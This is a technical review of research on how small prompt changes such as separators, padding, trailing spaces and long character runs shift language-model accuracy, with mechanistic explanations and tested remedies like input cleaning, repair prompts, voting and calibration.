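Su and colleagues got the most striking results from a single character by changing only the mark that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 separators, including the line break, on three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (school and university subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst separator, in percentage points. They tested GPT-4o only on MMLU.

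| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The paper's summary gives 23.5 instead of 25.0 for Qwen on MMLU, but its full results include a lower score when the separator is a dollar sign.

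A spread of 25 points means at least a quarter of the questions went from right to wrong when the best separator was replaced with the worst. But the spread is a poor measure of how much a typical choice matters, because one bad separator can produce all of it. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma solved 65% of the questions with a question mark between the examples and between 79% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 separators. GPT-4o fell to 33% with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon, but scored between 61% and 78.6% with the other separators.

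There is good evidence that the choice of separator can change the order of the models. Su and colleagues also claim that it can put any model in the lead, but the full MMLU results for the three small models don't support this if all three use the same separator. Qwen leads with 25 of the separators and Gemma with the other five, while Llama 3.1 8B never leads. Llama could come first only if a tester gave it a good separator and gave the other two bad ones.

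The effect can be even larger when the model has to learn the task from the examples. In Banking77, the model has to sort questions that customers might ask a bank into categories. The researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "class_00", which mean nothing without the examples. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B then ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. When the model had to look up an entry in a list, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator.

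The developer chooses the separator once, when writing the support chatbot's instructions, so customers can't cause this failure. But a bad choice would affect every customer, and the developer might blame the model for it.

### Whether larger and newer models are steadier

Su and colleagues conclude that model size doesn't help, but their results are mixed. Llama 3.1 70B had a smaller spread than the 8B model on two of the three question sets and a larger spread on the third, CommonsenseQA.

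Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *When Punctuation Matters*. They tested eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, varying the same kinds of detail as Sclar and colleagues. They also tested two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. The table compares the results on those ten.

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread across formats |
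|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

The small models had roughly four to six times the spread of the large ones, though the large models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Spread was only loosely related to accuracy. GPT-4.1 was only about 2 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B but had a sixth of its spread.

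*Brittlebench* tests newer models, and its changes are more like a space typed by accident. One test adds five spaces, five quotation marks or five line breaks at each end of the prompt. The next table gives each model's loss in accuracy with the most harmful of the three, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Loss with the most harmful padding |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 points |
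| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 points |

The two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, lost very little accuracy when characters were added at the ends, and some padding even raised Claude's accuracy slightly. The worst changes to the words themselves, such as typing errors, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. The paper describes frontier models as similarly susceptible to changes in the prompt, which is fair for changes to the words but not for characters added at the ends.

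The type of character also mattered. As the padding for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B gradually increased, spaces and line breaks did little harm, while quotation marks did more. This is mildly reassuring because a stray space or line break is probably the most common accident. But padding could change the ranking of the open models, and quotation marks and line breaks disturbed it more than any other change in the study.

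Larger models aren't always more stable. The 8B Qwen3 model lost more than twice as much as the 4B model, and *LANTERN* (2026), which tests models on altered questions, found that Phi-4 did poorly despite its 14 billion parameters. Training also seems to matter, because in the same study models trained to follow instructions were generally more stable than those that weren't.

Most of the evidence suggests that the best commercial models are now much steadier than small open ones, but GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread doesn't fit this pattern. GPT-4o is older than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and changing a separator is a different test from adding padding, but the way Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers may explain more of the gap than either difference.

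### The objection that scoring creates the sensitivity

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A program that searches for the letter B may reject a reply that gives the text of option B instead. If a change to the prompt makes the model phrase its answers differently, measured accuracy drops even though the answers are as good as before.

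The researchers wrote 12 versions of each prompt with GPT-4o's help, varying the wording of the instructions and the format of the options, and gave them to seven models. They scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. In the alternative method, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the full reply and decided whether it agreed with the correct answer.

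On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was only half a point. The paper also reports that accuracy varied by 17 points with the judge, but that is impossible for 12 results with a standard deviation of half a point, so the figure is probably a misprint for 1.7.

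The models' ranking also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the ranking remained unreliable there despite better scoring. On maths problems it was 0.96 under both scoring methods, because the conventional program for maths could recognise different ways of writing the same expression.

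A judge that accepted too many answers could also make results look stable, so people checked the replies to 50 questions from each of the six sets, with all 12 prompts. On 73% of the questions, the model was either always right or always wrong, whichever prompt it got. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt has little influence.

On the other 27% of questions, the answer was right with some prompts and wrong with others. Rigid scoring can't be the reason, because people had judged the replies. The share was 48% on GPQA Diamond and 14% on ARC-Challenge. As with GPT-3.5 and the added space, many answers on ARC-Challenge changed even though Gemma's accuracy was almost constant. These shares would be smaller for a single pair of prompts, since one different result among 12 is enough to count, and some of the changes may be due to variation between runs.

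### Which results the objection affects

Hua and colleagues reworded instructions and changed the format of the options. They didn't test changing only one space or separator, so their results don't apply directly to the other studies. How much the objection weakens each of those studies depends on how its researchers read the answers.

Misread replies are a serious problem for the separator study. Su and colleagues scored the open models by probability, but OpenAI's service didn't provide the probabilities they needed for GPT-4o. Instead, they used a program that looked for a letter from A to D at the start of the reply or after a phrase such as "the answer is". They had to write their own version because the original didn't read the replies correctly, but theirs would still mark a reply wrong if it gave only the text of the right option. With a question mark as the separator, GPT-4o scored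 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It seems more likely that the program misread many replies than that the question mark made GPT-4o so much less accurate, but someone would have to read the replies to be sure.

Some of the open models' scores also look suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.9% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options gives 20%, while Qwen2.5 7B averaged 81.7%. Such a large gap between models of similar size suggests the scoring didn't capture what Llama could do. Su and colleagues chose a simple test procedure for consistency and didn't try to get the best score from each model.

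Seleznyov and colleagues scored their small models in two ways. In one, the model wrote its answer, and a program tidied the text and checked for an exact match. In the other, the program picked the option with the highest probability. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across formats, in percentage points, for four of the eight models.

| Model | Exact match | Highest probability |
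|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.5 | 4.5 |

They conclude that models are more sensitive to format when they write out their answers. Exact matching could produce the same pattern by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Most of Gemma's sensitivity disappeared when the scoring method changed, but most of the smallest Llama model's sensitivity remained.

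Comparing probabilities was the steadier method here, but Hua and colleagues found it very unstable for Gemma 2 9B, so it doesn't make a result reliable in itself. One possible reason for the difference is that their prompts sometimes changed the option labels from letters to numbers, and the program may then have compared the probabilities of labels that the prompt didn't ask for.

Sclar and colleagues also mostly used probabilities to score answers, and they found even larger spreads in accuracy when they matched the text of the answer instead. Format had large effects on measured accuracy, but the results don't show how many of the answers a person would have considered different. *Brittlebench* asked its models to reply with a letter, so the 21.6-point loss of Llama 3.1 8B could partly be a failure to follow that instruction. This matters less for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had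 only small losses.

The result for a single space is the most reliable. Salinas and Morstatter asked for labels in a fixed format, wrote a program that also tried to read badly formatted replies, and counted invalid replies separately. Accuracy stayed level when they added the space, but it would have fallen if the space had made many replies unreadable. Scoring errors therefore probably explain few of the 500 changes. A greater weakness is that they did not rerun the unchanged prompts as a baseline.

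A scoring error in a study can also be a fault in an application. A customer reading a support chatbot's reply won't mind whether it says "B" or gives the text of option B. But if the reply goes to a program that accepts only the letter, a separator that changes the form of the answer can break the application even when the answer is right.

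## Why added characters change the computation

Strict scoring may explain some of the sensitivity to separators, but it can't explain why GPT-3.5 ignored a question that was still in its prompt. In that case, the added characters must have changed what the model computed. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each fits some kinds of insertion better than others. For example, a single trailing space and a thousand carriage returns cause errors for largely unrelated reasons.

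### A space at the end of the prompt

In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) show the trailing-space problem by giving GPT-2 an unfinished proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". GPT-2 correctly completes it with "one-eyed man is king." The researchers then add one space to the end of the prompt.

| End of the prompt | Its last tokens | Next token needed for the proverb | Probability of that token |
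|---|---|---|---|
| the | 262 | 530 (a space and "one") | 0.98 |
| the, space | 262, 220 | 505 ("one") | 0.0000005 |

With the extra space, GPT-2 continues with "ills of the world are seen" instead. Wherever "the one" occurred in the training text, the tokenizer encoded " one" as the single token 530, not as a space (220) followed by "one" (505), so the model learned not to expect an ordinary word after a separate space token.

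The same thing happens whenever a prompt stops partway through what would normally be one token. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Llama 3.2 1B the text "natural language processin", and it assigned the letter g a probability of only 0.2%. The tokenizer uses a single token for "processing", so the model had learned to predict something other than g after the tokens "process" and "in".

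Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition. When the start ended inside a token, Qwen3-32B continued Chinese sentences correctly 15.4% of the time. When the researchers moved the end back to the nearest token boundary, accuracy rose to 93.9%. Every model they tested lost more than 60 percentage points of accuracy when the start ended inside a token, whether the text was Chinese, German or program code. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family and often did worse. The researchers suspect that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text.

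English prompts avoid the problem if they end in a complete word with no space after it. Chat applications mostly avoid it too, because a special marker separates the user's message from the reply, so a stray space after a customer's question to the support chatbot doesn't leave the model in the middle of a word. The problem mainly affects developers who have a model continue a piece of text, as in the chess example. It probably doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 changed about 5% of its answers in Salinas and Morstatter's test, since a space at the start of the prompt changed about as many.

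Indentation in code can cause a similar problem. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) explains that tokenizers can merge a run of spaces into one token, so a prompt that stops partway through a line's indentation is unlike anything in the training text. Benchmark software also has to guard against this kind of error. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the program lm-eval moves any trailing space from the prompt to the start of the expected answer.

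### Different tokens inside the question

An added character in the middle of a question changes the tokens the model reads, but not the ones it has to write. Large models handle this fairly well. The models in *Broken Tokens?* kept most of their performance on text split into tokens at random points, and Zhuo and colleagues got a similar result with one token per character. Xu and colleagues don't think these results conflict with their own, because recognising a word split into unfamiliar tokens is a different task from producing one.

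This tolerance has limits. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that models' robustness to different tokenizations of the same string varies by language. *TokDrift* (2025) reports that changes with no effect on what a program does, such as editing whitespace or renaming variables, could substantially shift the output of nine coding models. Renaming a variable also changes the word the model reads, so only the whitespace edits are comparable to added characters.

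An added character can also introduce a token that almost never occurred in the model's training text. Such tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. Their rows in the embedding table may stay near their starting values or shrink towards zero. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for rows with these signs in a wide range of models. They then tested the suspect tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce a normal token, and counted a token as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1%. Undertrained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

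Several undertrained tokens involve characters that print nothing. In GPT-2, carriage return, tab and every other control character in the basic ASCII set except the line break appeared to be untrained. Land and Bartolo suspect that the training text was prepared differently from the text users send. In the Mistral models, most of the undertrained tokens were strings of punctuation that end in a carriage return. Cohere's Command R had several tokens for an English flag followed by invisible characters, which the researchers traced to a fault in a program that extracts text from Wikipedia.

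These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. All of OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the undertrained tokens in their vocabulary, but tokens that caused problems for Claude 2.1 did not cause them for the Claude 3 models. Undertrained tokens could explain why one rare character spoils an answer, but they don't explain the 2023 experiments well. In those experiments, GPT-3.5 also skipped a question after enough copies of "dog" or the letter "a", which are among the most common tokens in a model's training data.

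### Attention spread over filler

The length of an insertion could matter in itself. To process a token, each attention head gives every available token a score *s* and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

Here *a*ⱼ is the weight of token *j*, and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can draw on, so the weights add up to 1. A filler token with a low score still has a little weight, and a thousand of them together can have most of the total. The table illustrates this with invented scores, where ten relevant tokens each score 3 points above the filler.

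| Filler tokens | Attention left for the ten relevant tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 17% |

With 1,000 filler tokens, the relevant tokens' lead in score would have to grow from 3 points to about 7.6 to keep 95% of the attention on them. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that if the scores stay within fixed limits, softmax spreads the attention ever more evenly as the input gets longer. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives this as the reason models fail to find the right document in a very large collection, and tests versions of softmax that adjust to the length of the input.

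Unlike this sum, a real model has many heads in many layers, and some can learn to give meaningless tokens such low scores that even a thousand hardly matter. Attention also depends on position. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a bias towards the beginning and end of the input regardless of what is there. It also reports a model that, after ordinary training, put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of its context, so a model can evidently work with a small share of attention on that content. Attention to a filler token that adds almost nothing to the result also does less harm than attention to a misleading one.

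Du and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of attention to the filler by masking the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Accuracy still fell as the number of masked tokens grew, so they concluded that length reduces accuracy even without distraction.

Liu disputes this reading. Masked tokens keep their position numbers, so the model faces a long gap of a kind that never occurs in training. When models had to find a fact in 32,000 tokens, they got 96% to 99% right with neutral filler visible, but only 48% to 54% when Liu masked the same filler. Masking evidently lowers accuracy by itself, so it can't show the effect of length alone.

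Visible filler gives better evidence about dilution. In Liu's tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B, neutral text did little harm, but the same length of whitespace did a lot. If dilution depended only on how many tokens share the attention, both should have done about the same harm. Either this model gives whitespace higher attention scores than ordinary text, or whitespace disrupts it in some other way. One obvious difference is that whitespace is repetitive.

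### When a long run looks the same at any length

A language model computes its next token from one list of numbers, the final representation of the last token in the prompt. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a prompt with a copy in which the last token is repeated once. They prove that the two final representations become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, provided that the influence of position fades with distance.

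Attention weights add up to 1, so if 300 identical tokens share the attention equally, each gets 1/300, and adding one more token reduces this to 1/301. A common 16-bit number format rounds both fractions to the same number. Once rounding removes the difference between the final representations, the model must give both prompts the same answer.

Barbero and colleagues checked this inside Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, by asking it how many 1s a sequence contained. At about 50 1s, adding another changed the model's internal representation by an amount close to the limit of the number format's precision. With varied digits, the representations became indistinguishable only in longer sequences. When the task was to copy a string of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart, which made it easier for the model to distinguish two inputs.

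They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. It began to wrongly answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero was at the start of the row, when the prompt hinted that the answer might not be a 1, or when zeros and ones alternated. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that collapsed representations caused the errors, because the tests measured only the model's answers.

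The theory explains why a model confuses 999 carriage returns with 1,000 much better than it explains why a model skips a question, which matters more to a support chatbot's customers. Barbero and colleagues also show that information from early tokens has more routes to the final representation than information from later ones. On that basis alone, GPT-3.5 should have had more trouble with the second of Dropbox's two questions than with the first, but it skipped the first.

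*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* extends the proof to a case closer to Dropbox's, where a fixed piece of text is followed by a growing run of one token. As the run grows, the representation of its last copy approaches that of the same token with nothing before it, so the opening text's influence on that copy fades. In Llama 2, the output of the first attention layer came close to this state within 500 copies of a word. The proof covers only the last copy, though, and doesn't show that the model has lost the opening text, because tokens after the run can still attend to it directly.

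### Attention sinks

The same paper proposes a mechanism, involving attention sinks, that might lead a model to make errors. Attention sinks are tokens that receive far more attention than their content would justify, and the first token of a prompt is usually one. An attention head must distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant, and the first token can receive the surplus because all later tokens can attend to it. Researchers believe that this helps a model write fluently, since the surplus attention does little harm there.

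To create a sink, the model has to detect which token is first. According to the paper, Llama 2 does this in two steps:

1. In the first attention layer, some heads draw mainly on tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others to draw on, so its output looks different from the rest.
2. In the next layer, one or two neurons (single units of the network) respond to this difference and add very large values to the token's representation. Later layers then give that token a great deal of attention.

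A long run of one token disrupts the first step. Each token in the run attends to identical tokens, so the result resembles that of a token on its own. The neurons then respond to many of the copies as they would to the first token, and those copies become attention sinks. This took 450 copies in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the models. When they set the output of the suspected neurons to zero, the very large values dropped sharply for both the first token and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons produce both. They also wrote a patch that holds the neuron at its normal, low level only for tokens after the first. Without the patch, Llama 1 responded to one long run of "poem" by drifting into "poetry" and "rhymes", and to another with a passage about the United States in the 19th century.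 In the paper's example with the patch, the model keeps repeating "company" as instructed.

On other tasks, the patch changed accuracy by only −1.8 to +1.0 percentage points across five benchmarks and three models. The patch results are good evidence that the sink neurons contribute to the failure, but the results on repeated prompts are examples, without a success rate. The explanation also doesn't cover every case, since some words, such as "dust", produced no sinks in Llama 2 however often they occurred, and the first layer of the other models worked differently.

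Sinks also add to the dilution of attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink taking half the attention does more harm in a longer input, because more tokens must share the other half.

### Punctuation as a store of context

Even a few added commas or full stops, too few to fill a prompt or form a long run, may matter because models seem to use such tokens to hold information about the preceding text. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to reconstruct all the text before a token from the original model's internal representation of that token. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the token holds more context. In models from three families, punctuation and words like "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave the worst.

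The researchers then deleted punctuation from test questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU and on BABILong, in which a few relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong, original | BABILong, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 32.2 |
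| Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 33.3 |

Accuracy fell by about 1 point on MMLU and 3 to 5 points on the longer texts. Deleting common words such as "the" and "and" lowered it more, by 3 to 6.5 points on MMLU. Some of these deletions may have changed the meaning, so the researchers also had GPT-4o remove only the words and marks it classified as unnecessary. Accuracy still fell by 2 to 6 points.

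The deletions could have lowered the score without removing stored context, because text without commas is also harder to parse, splits into different tokens and looks less like the training text. The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about adding characters, because it removes them. If a model does store context at punctuation marks, it might store some at an extra mark in an odd place, or store context less well at a different separator between two examples. Razzhigaev and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

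### Whether any of this explains the carriage returns of 2023

The evidence for a cause is strongest where researchers changed that cause and little else, as Xu and colleagues did when they moved the end of a prompt to a token boundary, and as other researchers did when they altered the sink neurons. Evidence for the other causes is less direct. Dilution follows from the softmax formula, but Liu's results with neutral filler show that it needn't do much harm. The fading differences in Gemma and the rich representations of punctuation were observed alongside certain behaviour, but neither study changed them separately to test whether the behaviour would change too.

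Attention sinks fit the carriage-return results best. They depend on repetition rather than the character's meaning, they require hundreds or thousands of copies, and they arise with only some tokens. This selectivity would also fit the finding that 4,000 true backspaces had no effect on GPT-3.5, if the backspaces ever reached the model.

None of these studies tested the carriage-return case. The sink-neuron experiments asked models to repeat long runs of ordinary words, whereas Dropbox's engineers put a run of carriage returns between two questions and checked which question GPT-3.5 answered. Outsiders can't apply the patch to GPT-3.5 because OpenAI hasn't released its parameters, but they could test Llama 2 with a thousand carriage returns between two questions. If Llama 2 skipped the first question without the patch and answered both with it, that would be the first direct evidence that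 sinks cause this failure.

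## Remedies and how well they have been tested

A developer can remove added characters, such as a thousand carriage returns, without knowing whether attention sinks or something else made them harmful. If a program removes every added character before the model runs, the tokenizer produces the same tokens as for the plain question, so the answer can vary only as much as it would on a rerun. Salinas and Morstatter came across this by accident when Llama 2's software stripped the spaces they had added. No other remedy offers this guarantee, but it covers only characters that a program can recognise as unwanted.

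### Cleaning the input

Suppose the support chatbot's web page sends this question in JSON:

`Is there an\u00a0a\u200bpp for cafe\u0301s?`

After it come 1,000 copies of `\r` and 600 copies of `\\b`. The codes in the question stand for a no-break space, a zero-width space and an accent that attaches to the letter before it. A cleaning program could work through the string in five steps:

1. Decode the JSON, so that each code becomes the character it stands for.
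2. Normalize the text. Unicode has more than one way to encode some characters, and normalization picks one of them.
3. Delete unwanted control and invisible characters, and turn carriage returns into line breaks.
4. Collapse long runs to at most two line breaks in a row and at most 20 copies of any other short sequence.
5. Cap the length, here at 2,000 characters.

| Step | What changes in the example | Characters left |
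|---|---|---|
| Decode | each code becomes one character, but each `\\b` becomes a visible backslash and b | 2,228 |
| Normalize | e and its accent become é, and the no-break space becomes an ordinary space | 2,227 |
| Delete | the zero-width space disappears, and the carriage returns become line breaks | 2,226 |
| Collapse | 2 line breaks and 20 copies of `\b` remain | 68 |
| Cap | nothing | 68 |

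The model then receives "Is there an app for cafés?", two line breaks and a short run of `\b`. Deleting control characters didn't remove that run, because it consists of ordinary, visible characters. This visible form of backspace is the one that affected GPT-3.5 in Dropbox's experiments, so the first three steps aren't enough.

The limit of 20 copies is a compromise. It preserves the six zeros of 1000000 and is well below the 124 copies of a space and a capital I that made GPT-3.5 skip a question. But the tail still reaches the model, so the tokens are no longer guaranteed to be identical, and only testing can show whether the tail affects the answer. Collapsing a run is still less disruptive than refusing the whole prompt, as OpenAI's filter did with the transcripts of faint recordings.

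The order of the steps matters. If the program applied the 2,000-character cap first and the filler came before the question, it could keep only filler and cut off the question. A zero-width space between a letter and its accent would stop normalization from joining them, so it is safer to normalize again after deleting characters. If the message is still too long after these steps, asking the customer to shorten it is safer than cutting it without notice.

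Unicode normalization alone isn't enough to remove added characters. Its most common form, NFC, mainly joins letters with their accents. A broader form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as no-break spaces and full-width letters with their ordinary equivalents, as in the example. Neither removes zero-width spaces, variation selectors or carriage returns, so a developer who relied on either form would send Zhuo and colleagues' maths problems to the model with every selector in place. Another Unicode operation, NFKC_Casefold, removes most invisible characters, but it also lowercases the text because it is meant for comparing strings rather than preparing them for a reader.

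### What cleaning can break

Every step can damage some legitimate text.

| Text | Step that damages it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the file path `C:\new\reports` | decoding twice | `\n` becomes a line break and `\r` a carriage return |
| 2³ | NFKC | 23 |
| a family emoji | deleting zero-width joiners | a man, a woman and a girl as separate emoji |
| the flag of England | deleting invisible tag characters | a plain black flag |
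| Persian for "a letter" | deleting the zero-width non-joiner | the spelling of "names of" |
| "Sri" in Sinhala script, as in Sri Lanka | deleting the zero-width joiner | the joined consonants come apart |
| a Python program | collapsing spaces | the indentation, which is part of the program's meaning, is lost |

The Persian case is the most serious for a chatbot, because cleaning changes the question's meaning and the error isn't visible on the screen. A damaged emoji seldom affects an answer about refunds.

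A program can avoid most of this by checking the neighbouring characters. It can keep joiners and non-joiners between Persian or Sinhala letters and between emoji, and delete them between Latin letters. It can keep a variation selector after an emoji and delete one that follows an ordinary letter or another selector. That rule would still remove all the selectors in Zhuo and colleagues' experiment. For Persian and Sinhala, normalizing with NFC and deleting only control characters would be a cautious default.

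Source code needs a different setting because spaces, tabs and line breaks are part of it. Breitenbach and colleagues recommend that products offer a mode that passes the full range of characters to the model, for uses such as evaluating code. For other uses, they advise developers to choose cleaning that suits the input and the model, and to test their own application. They do not specify a cleaning procedure or test cleaned prompts, so their advice is based on the experiments that revealed the problem.

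Cleaning also has limits. Deleting every exclamation mark would repair "Fra!nce", but it would damage other text, since most exclamation marks belong where they are. Nor can cleaning determine which separator to use between two solved examples.

### Asking the model to repair the text

A language model can often detect that the mark in "Fra!nce" doesn't belong. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, tested a method in which a model repairs the text of each question in one call and answers the repaired question in a second. GPT-4o wrote the instructions for both calls. The researchers gave it pairs of damaged and original questions and had it work out an instruction that would turn the damaged version into the original, then did the same with questions and answers to get the instruction for the second call.

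GPT-4o also damaged the test questions in five ways. It scrambled letters within words, replaced letters with look-alikes such as "tīmês", moved words around, swapped in words that sound the same, or added a true but irrelevant detail. The table shows GPT-3.5's average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of maths problems. GPT-3.5 averaged 84.3% with a plain prompt and undamaged questions.

| Damage | Plain prompt | Prompt with worked examples | Repair, then answer |
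|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| An irrelevant detail | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

The method beat the plain prompt in every row, with its largest gain on irrelevant details, but some of the improvement may come from better prompting rather than from the repair. On MultiArith, one of the six sets, the prompt with worked examples solved 96.3% of the problems with scrambled letters, while the plain prompt solved 90.5% of the undamaged ones. The researchers give no results for their own method on undamaged questions, which would have separated the two effects.

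A second experiment gives better evidence that the repair itself helps. On problems with scrambled letters, repair without the special answering instruction raised accuracy from 69.1% to 73.8% on GSM8K and from 89.2% to 94.7% on a set of one-equation problems, almost all of the full method's gain. When GPT-3.5 was asked to repair the text and answer in a single step, its accuracy was lower than with the plain prompt in four of six comparisons. Zhuo and colleagues got better results from Qwen3-30B when it cleaned the text and solved the problem in one reply, so whether repair needs a separate call may depend on the model and the damage.

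The trial made the repair easier than it would be in practice, because GPT-4o wrote a separate instruction for each kind of damage. For look-alike characters, the instruction was to convert special characters to standard ones. For irrelevant details, it was to remove details that didn't affect the calculation. A support chatbot isn't told what kind of damage a question contains, and an instruction to drop irrelevant details could lead it to delete a fact the customer needs.

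Better models also have less to gain from the repair method. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini answered 254 multiple-choice maths problems. With a plain prompt, their average accuracy was 82.8% on the undamaged questions and between 77.4% and 81.9% on the damaged ones. The method added about 1 to 4 points. A single model's score on 254 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points. In a few cases the method lowered a model's score, such as from 87.8% to 85.4% for o1-mini on look-alike characters.

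Mu and colleagues report that the remedy uses 1.74 to 3 times as many tokens as a plain prompt. Much of the increase comes from writing the instructions, which is done once and which they averaged over only 254 questions. Without that step, a question with scrambled letters takes about 795 tokens instead of 628. For words that sound the same, the number nearly doubles. The customer also has to wait for two calls.

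They also tested an ordinary spelling checker, which takes almost no computing power. It raised accuracy in five of six comparisons, but always by less than the repair prompt. On the one-equation problems with scrambled letters, it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4% because it replaced some damaged words with the wrong ones.

None of the five kinds of damage involved invisible characters or long runs. The closest evidence on invisible characters is Zhuo and colleagues' trial of rewriting, which helped a lot with one selector per character and very little with three. Rewriting may also fail on a run of a thousand carriage returns, because the model that makes the repair has to read the run too. If it skips a question when asked to answer, it may also leave that question out of its clean copy. Breitenbach and colleagues varied the wording and format of their own instructions, but the runs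 still made the models depart from those instructions.

### Asking several times and taking a vote

A developer can also put the same question to the model in several formats and use the most common answer. One copy might have "Question:" and a line break, another "QUESTION-" and a tab. Suppose a poor format changes the answer one time in ten. If errors in five copies were independent, three or more of the five answers would change less than one time in a hundred. The real gain is smaller, because when the model gives two answers similar probabilities, several copies are likely to go wrong together.

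Running five copies costs five times as much as running one. Voting also requires comparing the answers, which is easy for labels and numbers, but a chatbot's free text would need one of the scanners' scoring methods. The copies must also differ in whatever causes the error. If all five contain a customer's thousand carriage returns, the majority answer may still be wrong.

Seleznyov and colleagues tested voting in their comparison of prompt formats. On ten tasks, voting reduced GPT-4.1's average spread between formats from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and accuracy stayed practically the same. These reductions are large relative to the original spread, but they narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats by less than 2 points, and voting costs several times as much. Voting makes more sense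 where a single wrong label has serious consequences.

The researchers tested an older version, called a template ensemble, on the eight small open models. It averages probabilities instead of counting votes, which lets one bad format outweigh several good ones. If four formats give "yes" a probability of 55% and a fifth gives it 1%, the average is 44% and the answer is "no", although "yes" would win a vote four to one. The ensemble reduced the spread significantly in four of the eight models, but it also lowered accuracy.

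Batch calibration, which needs no extra copies of the question, did better. Suppose a separator makes the model lean towards "negative" for every tweet it classifies. The program measures that leaning across a batch of *B* tweets and subtracts it. For a tweet *x*, it picks the label *y* with the highest value of

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − (1/*B*) × Σᵢ log *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to label *y*. Calibration significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models, raised average accuracy in all eight, and required almost no extra computation.

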